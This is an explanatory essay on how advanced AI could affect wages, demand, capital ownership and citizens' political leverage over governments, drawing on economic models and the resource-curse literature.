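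Exponential growth can close a gap of this size fairly quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If it kept growing at this rate, machines would match the human total in ten to eleven years and have a hundred times as much about five years after that. Estimates for the brain are extremely uncertain, but using the low or high end of Restrepo's range instead of 10¹⁷ would only move the first date to five or six years away or to thirteen.

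These dates are not forecasts of the labour share, because the ceiling applies only if AI can do every kind of bottleneck work, and no amount of hardware guarantees that. Counting the brain's operations is also a crude way to estimate the compute needed to copy a person's work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that a computer can add two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Some work may need far more compute than the brain appears to use, and some far less. Counting raw operations may also understate progress, because Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year.

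### Wages that rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years before they collapse. Tasks differ in complexity, which the economists interpret as the amount of compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do tasks up to a threshold of complexity that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. People can also do any task that machines do, as in Restrepo's model. Machines here include all capital that people can accumulate, such as factories, robots and computers.

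Automation can raise wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the remaining human work. But it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker easier to do without. The productivity effect is larger at first, but the crowding effect later outweighs it.

Workers can lose their advantage well before machines can do everything. The turning point comes when the share of tasks machines can do equals machines' share of the combined supply of machines and labour. This is 50% if the two are in equal supply, and about 91% if there is ten times as much machine capacity as labour. In one such example, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. Beyond the turning point, some people work alongside machines on tasks that both can do, and output becomes a simple sum, as in Restrepo's model.

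Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by about 1% a year but never run out | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly at first, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

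In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stand still. With the paper's settings, the wage after the collapse is a little over a third of the starting wage. In the scenario with a bout of automation, wages recover because investors eventually build so many machines that people become scarce again in the tasks only they can do.

Restrepo, by contrast, assumes that the economy is organised efficiently and proves that workers' total pay after AGI is at least as high as before. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they could earn more in that zone than outside it, the economy would not be efficient.

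The two results are consistent because they make different comparisons. Restrepo's "before" is an economy with no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no machines, assuming the same general level of technology. The invented economy of calculators and repairers follows the same pattern. The wage starts at 0.5, rises while production needs both people and machines, and returns to 0.5 at the end. Workers end up no worse off than if machines had never existed, but much worse off than at the peak. Workers today already benefit from production that needs both, so Korinek and Suh's comparison is more useful for judging what they could lose.

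The route also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if computers already have the necessary abilities but compute is scarce, total pay rises smoothly as compute grows, although wages in a particular trade may dip. If compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, wages can jump up or down, and automating the last task a group of workers can do always cuts their pay. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios are closer to this second case, because abilities advance on a fixed schedule while investors need time to build machines.

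Some workers may earn unusually high pay before AI automates their own tasks. Lichtenberg sees signs of this among construction workers on data centre projects, who earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other projects. This is weak evidence for the model, because a building boom would raise their pay even if AI were not about to replace anyone.

The models also differ on whether human work runs out. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if enough complex tasks always remain, whereas Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do them all. Society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that people keep even though machines could do them, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. Restrepo classes judicial work as supplementary and expects no such wage growth.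 In Korinek and Suh's model, every task is hard to do without, so a task reserved for people becomes more valuable as the rest of the economy grows. Tasks that are hard to do without, known as weak links, are also central to the debate over whether displacement would ever be complete.

Slowing automation could also protect wages, but at the expense of output. In a version of the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wants the fastest wage growth starts to hold back automation after year 14. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually it amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

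When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model, wages eventually collapse even if there are always tasks left for humans. In their example, wages peak after about 10 years and workers lose their advantage after 25. They also find that automating research can restart wage growth after a collapse, but they don't model scarce resources and automated research together, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

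### Objections to Restrepo's model

Critics have objected to nearly every assumption behind Restrepo's result. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that compute can replace all human work. People watch sport because humans struggle and achieve something, so a machine that ran faster than any athlete would not be a substitute. They add that this may not matter much for growth, because output could grow without limit as long as AI did enough of the other tasks, even if it never did all of them.

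The labour share depends partly on how much people would pay for human work as they got richer. If spending on live sport rose more slowly than income, athletes would keep their jobs but their share of income would shrink. If people spent most of each increase in income on things that only other people could provide, labour could keep a substantial share. Restrepo's model rules out this second outcome by assuming that a finite amount of compute can overcome every bottleneck, so the model isn't evidence against it.

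Thompson and colleagues make a related objection to constant returns to scale. Restrepo's formula converts work into consumers' well-being as well as into goods, but as people's incomes rise, they spend a larger share of their money on things such as healthcare, entertainment and education. They may also want status goods that lose their appeal when everyone has them, or want work itself because it lets them create and learn. These shifts could make some human services more important than they are in the model. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals, however, could limit growth without helping workers.

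They doubt that workers would gain because, even if going from no automation to full automation makes workers better off, going from today's partial automation to full automation might not. Korinek and Suh's simulations support this objection, as does the historical finding, cited by Thompson and colleagues, that wages fall when machines take over the tasks that require the most expertise.

The remaining economic objection is that Restrepo assumes compute will keep growing. Growth in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 to only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can make up for some of this slowdown. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and without further gains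 in efficiency, doubling compute would roughly double its cost.

Recent spending suggests that this is a serious constraint. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Four of the five now invest more than their operations bring in. Over the first nine months of the year, the five companies' investment equalled 2.3% of US GDP. If that share doubled every year, it would pass a third of GDP within four years. Annual growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ten more years of growth at recent rates would therefore require much cheaper computing, or an economy that AI had already made much larger.

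Thompson and colleagues add that automation may be possible long before it is cheap enough to be worth doing. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already perform, which found that employing people would still make sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Some AI prices are falling much faster. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch AI estimate that AI of a given quality becomes 13 times cheaper each year. However, that estimate is based on the cost of answering multiple-choice science questions, and running the AI is only part of the cost of automating work in a warehouse or a clinic. The objection is a good reason to expect delays, but it would overturn Restrepo's long-run result only if compute stopped growing before it far exceeded the compute equivalent of human work.

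Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would receive the wages in the formula. Restrepo assumes competitive markets in which everyone earns what they add to output. If the owners of AI systems became rich enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules for sharing income, and workers might need public payments to live on. Restrepo agrees that distribution would be a central problem, because most income would go to the owners of compute, and suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource.

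## Customers, owners and resources in an economy run by AI

Wages pay for most of what people buy, and savings from wages pay for some of the factories, power plants and machines that firms build. If most income went to the owners of compute, as in Restrepo's model, the owners might spend too little, leaving firms without customers, or save too little, leaving firms without money to invest. Economists have modelled both dangers.

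### Firms that lay off one another's customers

A company that replaces an employee with AI saves a salary. It also loses a little business because the former employee has less to spend, but most of the lost spending would have gone to other companies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this as a game and finds that firms automate more than is good for their own profits.

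The players are identical firms in one industry. They all choose at the same time what share of their jobs to hand to AI, and all of them can foresee the effect on demand. If a firm automates a share α of its jobs, and the industry as a whole automates an average share ᾱ, the firm's profit per job changes by:

sα − ½kα² − ℓᾱ

Here s is the saving on each automated job, k measures how quickly further jobs become harder to automate, and ℓ is the spending the industry loses for each automated job.

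In the paper's illustrative example, a worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30, so replacing the worker saves 70. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry 35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the firm that lays off the worker loses only 5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other 30. Fitting AI into the business costs almost nothing for the first job and 100 for the last.

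Each firm keeps automating until integrating the next job would cost more than the 65 the firm gains from it (70 minus its own loss of 5), which happens at 65% of jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the whole loss of 35 and stop at 35% of jobs. The table shows how one firm's profit per job changes compared with no automation.

| | Other six firms automate 35% | Other six firms automate 65% |
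|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| This firm automates 65% | +10.6 | +1.6 |

Each of the seven firms earns more by automating 65%, whatever the others do. All seven therefore do so, and each gains 1.6 instead of the 6.1 it could have gained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Workers' average income, including the pay they recover, also falls to 54.5 instead of 75.5.

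More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate only 35% of jobs because it would bear the whole loss of sales, while firms in a very crowded industry would automate 70%. More productive AI also widens the gap, because each firm hopes to use it to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not conclude that better AI makes people poorer overall, since it also makes goods cheaper.

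### Why a basic income would not stop the layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether several popular remedies would change how many jobs firms choose to automate. A universal basic income would not, because everyone receives the same payment whether or not they have lost a job. It raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount, so a firm still gains 65 from the first job it automates. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason, since a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still makes the most money by automating 65% of its jobs.

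The firms could agree to limit automation, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and none can easily see how much its rivals have automated. Even if six of the seven kept to it, they would settle on 40%, because they would ignore the harm to the seventh.

Retraining would help to the extent that laid-off workers found well-paid jobs. If they recovered all their lost pay, the problem would disappear, and if they earned more than before, firms would automate too little. According to the paper, displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses. Sharing profits with workers would help less. In the example, even sharing all the profits would lower automation only from 65% to about 61%. Firms would not share profits voluntarily, because each dollar they shared would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

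Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job, equal to the harm done to other firms. In the example, a tax of 30 would cut the gain from automating from 65 to 35, and firms would stop after automating 35% of jobs. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the lost demand and allow a lower tax later. A tax authority could estimate automation from payroll and purchasing records, but this would be difficult because AI usually takes over some of the tasks in a job rather than the whole job at once.

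The paper's only argument against basic income is that it would not correct firms' incentives. A basic income would still protect living standards.

The size of the problem depends on what the industry in the model represents. Hardly anyone spends half their pay on products from the industry they work in, so the example makes more sense if the seven firms represent most of the economy. In that case the owners' spending, which the basic model leaves out, matters too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that including that spending narrows the gap between 35% and 65% but doesn't close it under plausible settings.

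### When owners already have enough

The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and everyone can be better off. When machines take over the groves too, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

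Imas then puts numbers on a larger economy. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60% of income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, which averages 62 cents. People also do 38 units of spending that doesn't depend on their income. Output then equals this base spending divided by the share of each extra dollar that people save:

38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

Now AI cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. Most income goes to owners, so people spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar on average. If cheaper goods raise base spending only to 40, output falls by almost half:

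40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

Base spending would have to double, to about 76.5, to keep output at 100. The result depends on whether rich people would find enough new things to buy. Imas thinks they probably would, because people now buy things that past generations never imagined, such as air conditioning, international travel and video games. The simple version of the model also assumes that nobody invests the money owners save. Imas concludes that weak demand could slow growth but probably wouldn't make the economy shrink, partly because governments would step in first.

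Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds a feedback loop. Layoffs weaken demand, which reduces profits, and firms then automate more to cut costs. New jobs counteract this loop. If firms create them quickly enough, the labour share holds steady or rises. If they create them somewhat too slowly, the share falls and then settles. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the loop reinforces itself and the labour share falls to zero unless the government intervenes.

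Chen presents this as a stress test, not a forecast. The worst case is hard to reconcile with Chen's estimate that firms would eventually automate only about half of all tasks, since people would presumably still earn something from the rest. Chen's more useful point is that the best-paid fifth of Americans do about 59% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI can take over. Layoffs among them would hurt shops and mortgage lenders more than one would expect from the number of jobs lost. The 59% figure also makes it harder to believe that well-off people soon have all they want.

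American consumers have kept spending while wages have lagged behind. Fortune (2026) reported in September that workers' share of US income was the lowest on record and that profit margins kept reaching new highs. But the economist Gregory Daco thinks the productivity gains behind this mostly predate the AI boom.

Another economist, Dean Baker, compares total pay with total consumer spending. Pay equalled 75–76% of consumption from 2013 until the pandemic, according to Futurism's *Pop It Now*. Dir.bg's *Изкуственият интелект води не до "ера на благоденствието", а до по-ниски заплати* reports that the figure was below 72% by the second half of 2025. The drop equals about $1 trillion a year of spending that wages no longer support. Baker attributes that spending to high share prices, venture capital and data centre construction. This is some evidence that owners do spend, though people who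 spend because their shares have risen may stop when the shares fall.

### When too few people save

In the model in *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2019), the economy shrinks because people save too little.

People in the model live for two periods of 30 to 40 years. They work in the first and live on their savings in the second. They buy "corn", which stands for goods made by machines and software, and "prayers", which stand for services that only people can provide. Some workers can write software or provide services, while others can only provide services. At first, software wears out within a generation. Then a technical advance allows 70% of it to last into the next.

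Software that lasts is worth more, so programmers' pay rises and more people take up programming. But the old software piles up, and firms need fewer new programmers. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, co-author Laurence Kotlikoff explains that new programmers are in effect competing with dead ones. Programmers who are no longer needed go back to providing services, where the extra competition lowers everyone's pay. Young people with lower wages save less, and some of what they save goes into buying the rights to old software, which leaves even less for buildings and machines. Eventually the economy has better software than ever but too little equipment to use it with.

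The table gives the simulated changes from the starting point when workers save 20% of their wages and when they save 85%.

| | Saving 20%: peak | Saving 20%: long run | Saving 85%: peak | Saving 85%: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | +7.8% | −4.2% | +25.6% | +16.8% |
| Wages | +7.6% | −24.8% | +20.5% | −2.2% |
| Physical capital | No rise | About −65% | +8.7% | −35.8% |

In the low-saving case, the first young generation is 14.2% better off over its lifetime, while generations born in the long run are 16.5% worse off. In the high-saving case, later generations have slightly lower wages but are better off because they earn more interest.

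Saving 85% of wages is far from normal, and Benzell and colleagues argue that even 20% is generous given the return on capital it implies. The bad outcome also depends on assuming that software can't easily replace equipment, which would make a shortage of equipment matter less, and that parents leave nothing to their children. Kotlikoff defends the second assumption by pointing to the debts and environmental damage that older generations leave behind, but many families do pass on homes and savings. Imas adds that periods of 30 years or more give governments and pension funds plenty of time to respond.

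More spending by owners would help in Imas's model, where firms lack customers, but hurt in *Robots Are Us*, where firms lack capital. A government that taxed savers to fund consumer spending could therefore solve the shortage of customers but worsen the shortage of capital. *Robots Are Us* finds that well-designed redistribution can prevent the long-run loss, but that cruder measures, such as limiting intellectual property rights or restricting the supply of labour, can make it worse.

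### Production for machines

Production could shift away from what people consume without a slump if owners invested the money they didn't want to spend. In a version of Imas's example that includes investment, firms at first invest 15% of output. After wages collapse, they would have to invest more than half of output to keep it from falling. If they can't find enough profitable projects, output falls to about 37. If they can, most of the economy produces equipment rather than things for people to consume.

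Ordinary decisions about profit could shift resources from serving people to building AI. Investors put their savings where returns are highest. If AI is the best investment, the money goes to data centres, the power plants that supply them and the factories that make their parts. Suppliers also move to the more profitable work, and a builder who used to put up houses may earn more from data centres. As AI takes over design and construction, more of the companies that buy machines are themselves automated.

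People need not become poorer when consumption falls as a share of output. If output rose from 100 to 400 while consumption fell from 85% to 45% of it, people would consume 180 instead of 85. But they would lose out if machines needed the same land, water or energy as people, and the supply of those resources could not grow as fast as the economy.

People normally invest so that they or their heirs can consume more later. This is why Scott Alexander doubted that an economy of machines trading with machines would form by itself. But in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that human or AI owners who value wealth for its own sake might reinvest forever.

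### What AI already takes from other fields

The five big technology companies whose investment has reached 2.3% of US GDP compete with other fields for money. When their operations don't bring in enough to fund that investment, they have to use their reserves or attract other people's savings, some of which might otherwise have paid for housing or hospital equipment. This doesn't prove that other fields have lost investment, because a boom can also draw in money from abroad or money that would have sat idle.

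AI's use of electricity is still small on a world scale. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity in March 2026 was equivalent to 20.2 million H100 chips. At 700 watts each, the maximum for an H100, that many chips would use about 14 gigawatts before cooling, or roughly 0.4% of the electricity the world generates. The actual chips may use less, because newer ones do more work per watt.

If AI's computing capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year and chips became no more efficient, in about six years AI would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now. Efficiency will improve, and a shortage of power would slow the growth. But AI companies would be competing with households and other industries for electricity well before demand reached that level, first in the places where data centres cluster.

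Chip factories take years to build. In the short run, a factory that switches to AI chips makes fewer parts for cars, phones and medical scanners. But part of the growth in AI computing power comes from better designs, which need no extra factory space.

AI also attracts skilled people. Higher pay on American data centre projects gives construction workers a reason to leave housing or road building. *Robots Are Us* simulates such a drain in an economy where service workers depend on highly skilled colleagues. When software becomes more durable, the pay of highly skilled workers jumps by 26%, and the share of them working in services falls from 50% to about 40%. The colleagues they leave behind become less productive, so their wages rise by only 0.2%. Later, demand for new software falls, and the share of highly skilled workers in services rises to about 68%. A field that loses staff to AI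 may therefore get people back, though they may be different people and less well trained.

### Living on capital instead of wages

People can live well without wages, as many retired people do, and still be valuable customers. A person who owned shares in AI companies would receive part of their earnings and could spend it on food, travel or a concert. As long as owners keep control of their companies and want goods for themselves, firms have a reason to produce those goods.

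Public payments to everyone else also become easier to afford as the economy grows. Suppose total income is 100 and workers earn 60. If AI doubles income but cuts the labour share to 5%, wages fall to 10, and a government would have to transfer 50, a quarter of all income, to leave workers no worse off than before. If AI raises income tenfold with the same 5% share, wages are 50, and a transfer of 10, or 1% of income, would be enough.

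More modest forecasts show a similar pattern. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), workers need transfers of 2.7% of GDP to avoid losing out if AI raises growth only to 2.1% and the labour share falls to 56.6%. If growth reaches 4.1%, they need none, even though the labour share falls further, to 51.4%. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers gain most if AI is much better than people at the jobs it takes, because prices then fall further and the remaining human work becomes more valuable. This assumes that some human work remains.

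These calculations show that a rich society could afford to look after people who don't work, but not that anyone would be required to pay for it. Even workers who had been compensated in full would receive a shrinking share of the total.

### Who owns the assets

Only people who own capital can live on it. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own most shares, and many people have little beyond their home, their future pay and a claim on the state pension. Someone with no savings who loses a job to AI gains nothing when AI companies' profits rise. The problem is worse in countries with no AI industry to tax. In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel asks how countries outside the AI supply chain could get a share of the gains.

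Imas would prefer to spread ownership before wages disappear. A government would build up a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments, and pay every citizen a dividend from it. Alaska already runs such a fund. Citizens could not sell their stakes, because some would sell out of need or fall for a scam and be left with neither wages nor capital. The fund could ease both shortages that economists have modelled, because its dividends would support spending while it continued to invest.

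Other proposals concentrate on the transition. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Robert Litan proposes insuring workers against disruption from AI. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining and temporary insurance make sense if there are other jobs to move to, but otherwise people need a permanent income from another source.

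Public payments also compete with other claims on the budget. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine how different combinations of faster growth, job losses, inequality and a higher capital share would affect US federal debt. Governments that rely on taxing wages would have to raise more of their revenue from profits and wealth, which owners can often move abroad.

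Even people who start with plenty of capital could slowly end up with a smaller share of total wealth. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth, and AI-run funds with no human beneficiaries own the other 10%. Both earn 6% a year, but people spend half of their return while the funds reinvest everything. After about 76 years, the funds own half of all wealth. People are by then nearly ten times as rich as before, so they have lost relative power without becoming poor. If the funds earned higher returns than people, this would happen much sooner.

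The law could prevent this by requiring every fund to have human owners, as companies ultimately do now. Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument therefore expect AI-run companies to keep paying their shareholders, with power ending up with a small group of rich people instead. This is plausible, because shareholders today receive large profits from companies whose daily work they barely understand. However, it would protect only people who own shares.

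### Who enforces the rights

Property rights are secure only if someone enforces them. Each person is already far weaker than everyone else combined, but most people in well-governed countries don't live in fear of losing their savings. Courts and police protect them, and the people who run these institutions have a stake in doing so because they own property too. Defenders of property rights as a safeguard argue that the law could protect people from more capable AI in the same way.

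The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people currently hold every post in the system. Judges and police officers can refuse an unjust order, and workers can strike if a government seizes their pensions. If AI did most of this work, property rights would depend much more on whoever controlled the AI. Large owners might protect themselves through lawyers, lobbying and control of the AI systems, but a pensioner with a few shares could not.

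Dividends and basic incomes paid by a government are more fragile than private property, because the government can vote to cut them. Recipients can threaten to vote the government out, but if they no longer work, they can't threaten to strike or deprive it of income tax.

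## Why governments might come to depend less on their citizens

Besides income tax, a government needs soldiers and police officers to enforce its decisions, and officials to carry them out. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that Europeans gained much of their political power from such needs. Rulers needed money and men to fight wars, but their subjects could hide both, or revolt, so rulers often bargained with them. Over the centuries, these bargains helped create parliaments with a say over taxes, and later helped bring about public services and wider voting rights.

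Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly to extend the idea of implicit alignment to the state. If rulers granted rights because they needed people's help, AI that supplied money, force and administration would remove one reason to keep those rights.

### Taxes on wages

A government that relies on wage taxes collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a financial reason to run good schools, build roads and keep the courts reliable. It also needs citizens' goodwill, because it can't afford to force everyone to pay.

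AI could shrink this source of revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, reproduce a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise:

highest labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the government can raise at most 37.5% of GDP by taxing work when the labour share is 60%, and at most 4.8% when the labour share is 5%.

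The government could tax profits instead of wages and might end up richer. But it would depend on far fewer taxpayers, and a finance minister whose revenue came mainly from ten AI companies would listen closely to what those companies wanted. Residents would keep some influence over the government through taxes on homes and shopping, which are harder to move abroad than profits. If people paid those taxes out of a public income, however, the government would only be getting back money it had given them.

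### Soldiers and police

Governments that drew their armies from the general population had a reason to educate people and keep them loyal. Kulveit and colleagues credit this with helping to spread public education and political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

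Governments also need staff to watch their citizens. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, for a population of some 16 million. With AI, a much smaller force could read messages, recognise faces and spot a planned protest early enough to stop it. That would also leave fewer employees who might refuse to take part.

Physical force is harder to automate, so governments still need officers to make arrests and troops to hold a city, and these people can refuse orders. Companies that supply AI can refuse too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* that his company had refused to let its models run autonomous weapons, even in the face of legal sanctions. A company's refusal is a weaker check than an army's, because it depends on a few executives instead of thousands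 of soldiers, and a government can look for another supplier.

### Officials

Laws take effect through the people who apply them. A benefits officer can accept a late form, and a civil servant can ask for the legal basis of an instruction or refuse to carry it out. A modern administration and economy also need educated people. Kulveit and colleagues think that investment in schooling and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

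AI could process files around the clock, apply rules consistently and put new ones into effect almost at once. Citizens would gain from some of this, since officials who can use their discretion to be kind can also use it to take bribes or act on prejudice. But a minister with a fully automated department could carry out an unlawful order without persuading anyone to help. Parliament could guard against this by requiring a named official to approve each serious decision and give reasons, as long as the official had enough time and knowledge to disagree.

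AI will probably weaken these three ties at different times. Officials do the kind of office work that AI already does well. Governments can tax wages for as long as people earn them, and they still need people to use physical force. A government that had automated its ministries but not its army would still have to worry about what its soldiers thought.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes and profits, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that did all the work would remove the first reason. Governments would have less incentive to pay for schools, and companies would have none to pay salaries. People would become poorer and find it harder to press their demands, which would weaken the second reason.

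The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A state that gets most of its income from such resources is called a rentier state, and its rulers can sell oil abroad whether or not their citizens can read. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people in its ministries and army. AI would keep improving and could do the work of those officials and soldiers.

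Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Governments that lost their economic incentive to support citizens might still support them. Democracies already support pensioners and people with severe disabilities, partly because these people and their families vote. The intelligence curse would therefore take full effect only if citizens' votes, as well as their work, stopped mattering to governments. Drago and Laine themselves think democracy is probably necessary for escaping it.

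### What oil did to governments

Rulers have used similar oil wealth very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

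Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they fear losing power. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people in an autocracy with advanced AI, because such a government could detect a revolt early and return to repression once the danger had passed.

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent officials, working courts and a critical press. It invested the income in a public fund that is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But about 70% of the state's revenue comes from other sources, and Norwegians still work, serve in the army and run the ministries. Norway shows that a democracy can survive when its government depends somewhat less on its people, but surviving would be much harder if the government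 didn't need them at all.

Political scientists disagree about how far oil harms democracy in general. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached a different result by following each country over time. They found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because the two groups differ in many ways besides oil.

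Studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. The link between oil and lasting autocracy appears mainly from the 1970s onward, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep profits that foreign companies used to take. If the same holds for AI, the danger would be greatest where a government owned the AI industry or could take most of its profits.

The evidence that oil helps keep dictators in power is stronger than the evidence that it brings down democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The oil record is therefore a clearer warning for autocracies than for established democracies. But every oil state has needed human workers, soldiers and officials, so the record doesn't show what would happen without them.

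### Taxing AI by the token

Irwin and colleagues propose to replace some of the lost revenue with a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens a model processes when someone uses it. If the use costs $1 and the tax is 10%, the AI company pays the government $0.10. The tax would apply to AI services sold to final customers but not to AI that one business sells to another.

The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens to be taxed. It would first try to verify the AI company's reported count without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on typical use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue, and the companies could not avoid the tax by recording their profits elsewhere. AI that people run on their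 own computers would be harder to tax. Irwin and colleagues also discuss the risks that the tax would discourage innovation and that countries with leading AI companies would block it.

A token tax would help pay for public services, but it would not restore citizens' bargaining power. A government that relied on it for revenue would depend on AI much as a rentier state depends on oil. Because the tax falls on final customers, the government would still have a reason to want people who could afford AI services. That reason would matter less if automated companies traded mainly with one another, and exempting businesses from the tax would then cost the government much of its revenue.

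### Whether elections and courts could last

Tilly's account explains how people won rights, which may differ from how they keep them. Elections and courts are explicit controls, which people use deliberately to direct or restrain a government. They would not stop working as soon as a government no longer needed wage taxes. Parties that lose an election hand over power partly because they expect to win again, and this expectation doesn't depend on whether voters have jobs. Politicians would also still compete for the votes of people who lived on dividends.

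Courts rely on officials and police to carry out rulings against the government, and AI might replace some of these people. If only the head of government controlled the AI systems in the police and the ministries, that person could ignore a lost election, and a judge would have nobody to enforce a ruling. Parliament could reduce this danger by requiring the systems to refuse unlawful orders and by giving courts and opposition parties the power to inspect them.

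Voters also have to understand enough to judge what a government has done. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Citizens' own AI advisers could help, as long as neither the government nor a single company controlled them.

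The order of events also matters. Norway had strong institutions before it had oil money. Citizens who want constitutional limits on how a government uses AI have more power to demand them while they can still strike and the government still relies on their taxes.

A breakdown of democracy is far from certain even if AI becomes as capable as people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome, in which AI concentrates the economy so heavily that democratic institutions fail. Carvalho also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

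### Visible crises and slow losses

Governments might miss the easiest time to add such protections. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions respond to visible crises and neglect slow losses. For example, a wave of layoffs may bring an emergency budget within weeks, while few people notice when the last official who understood a benefits system retires.

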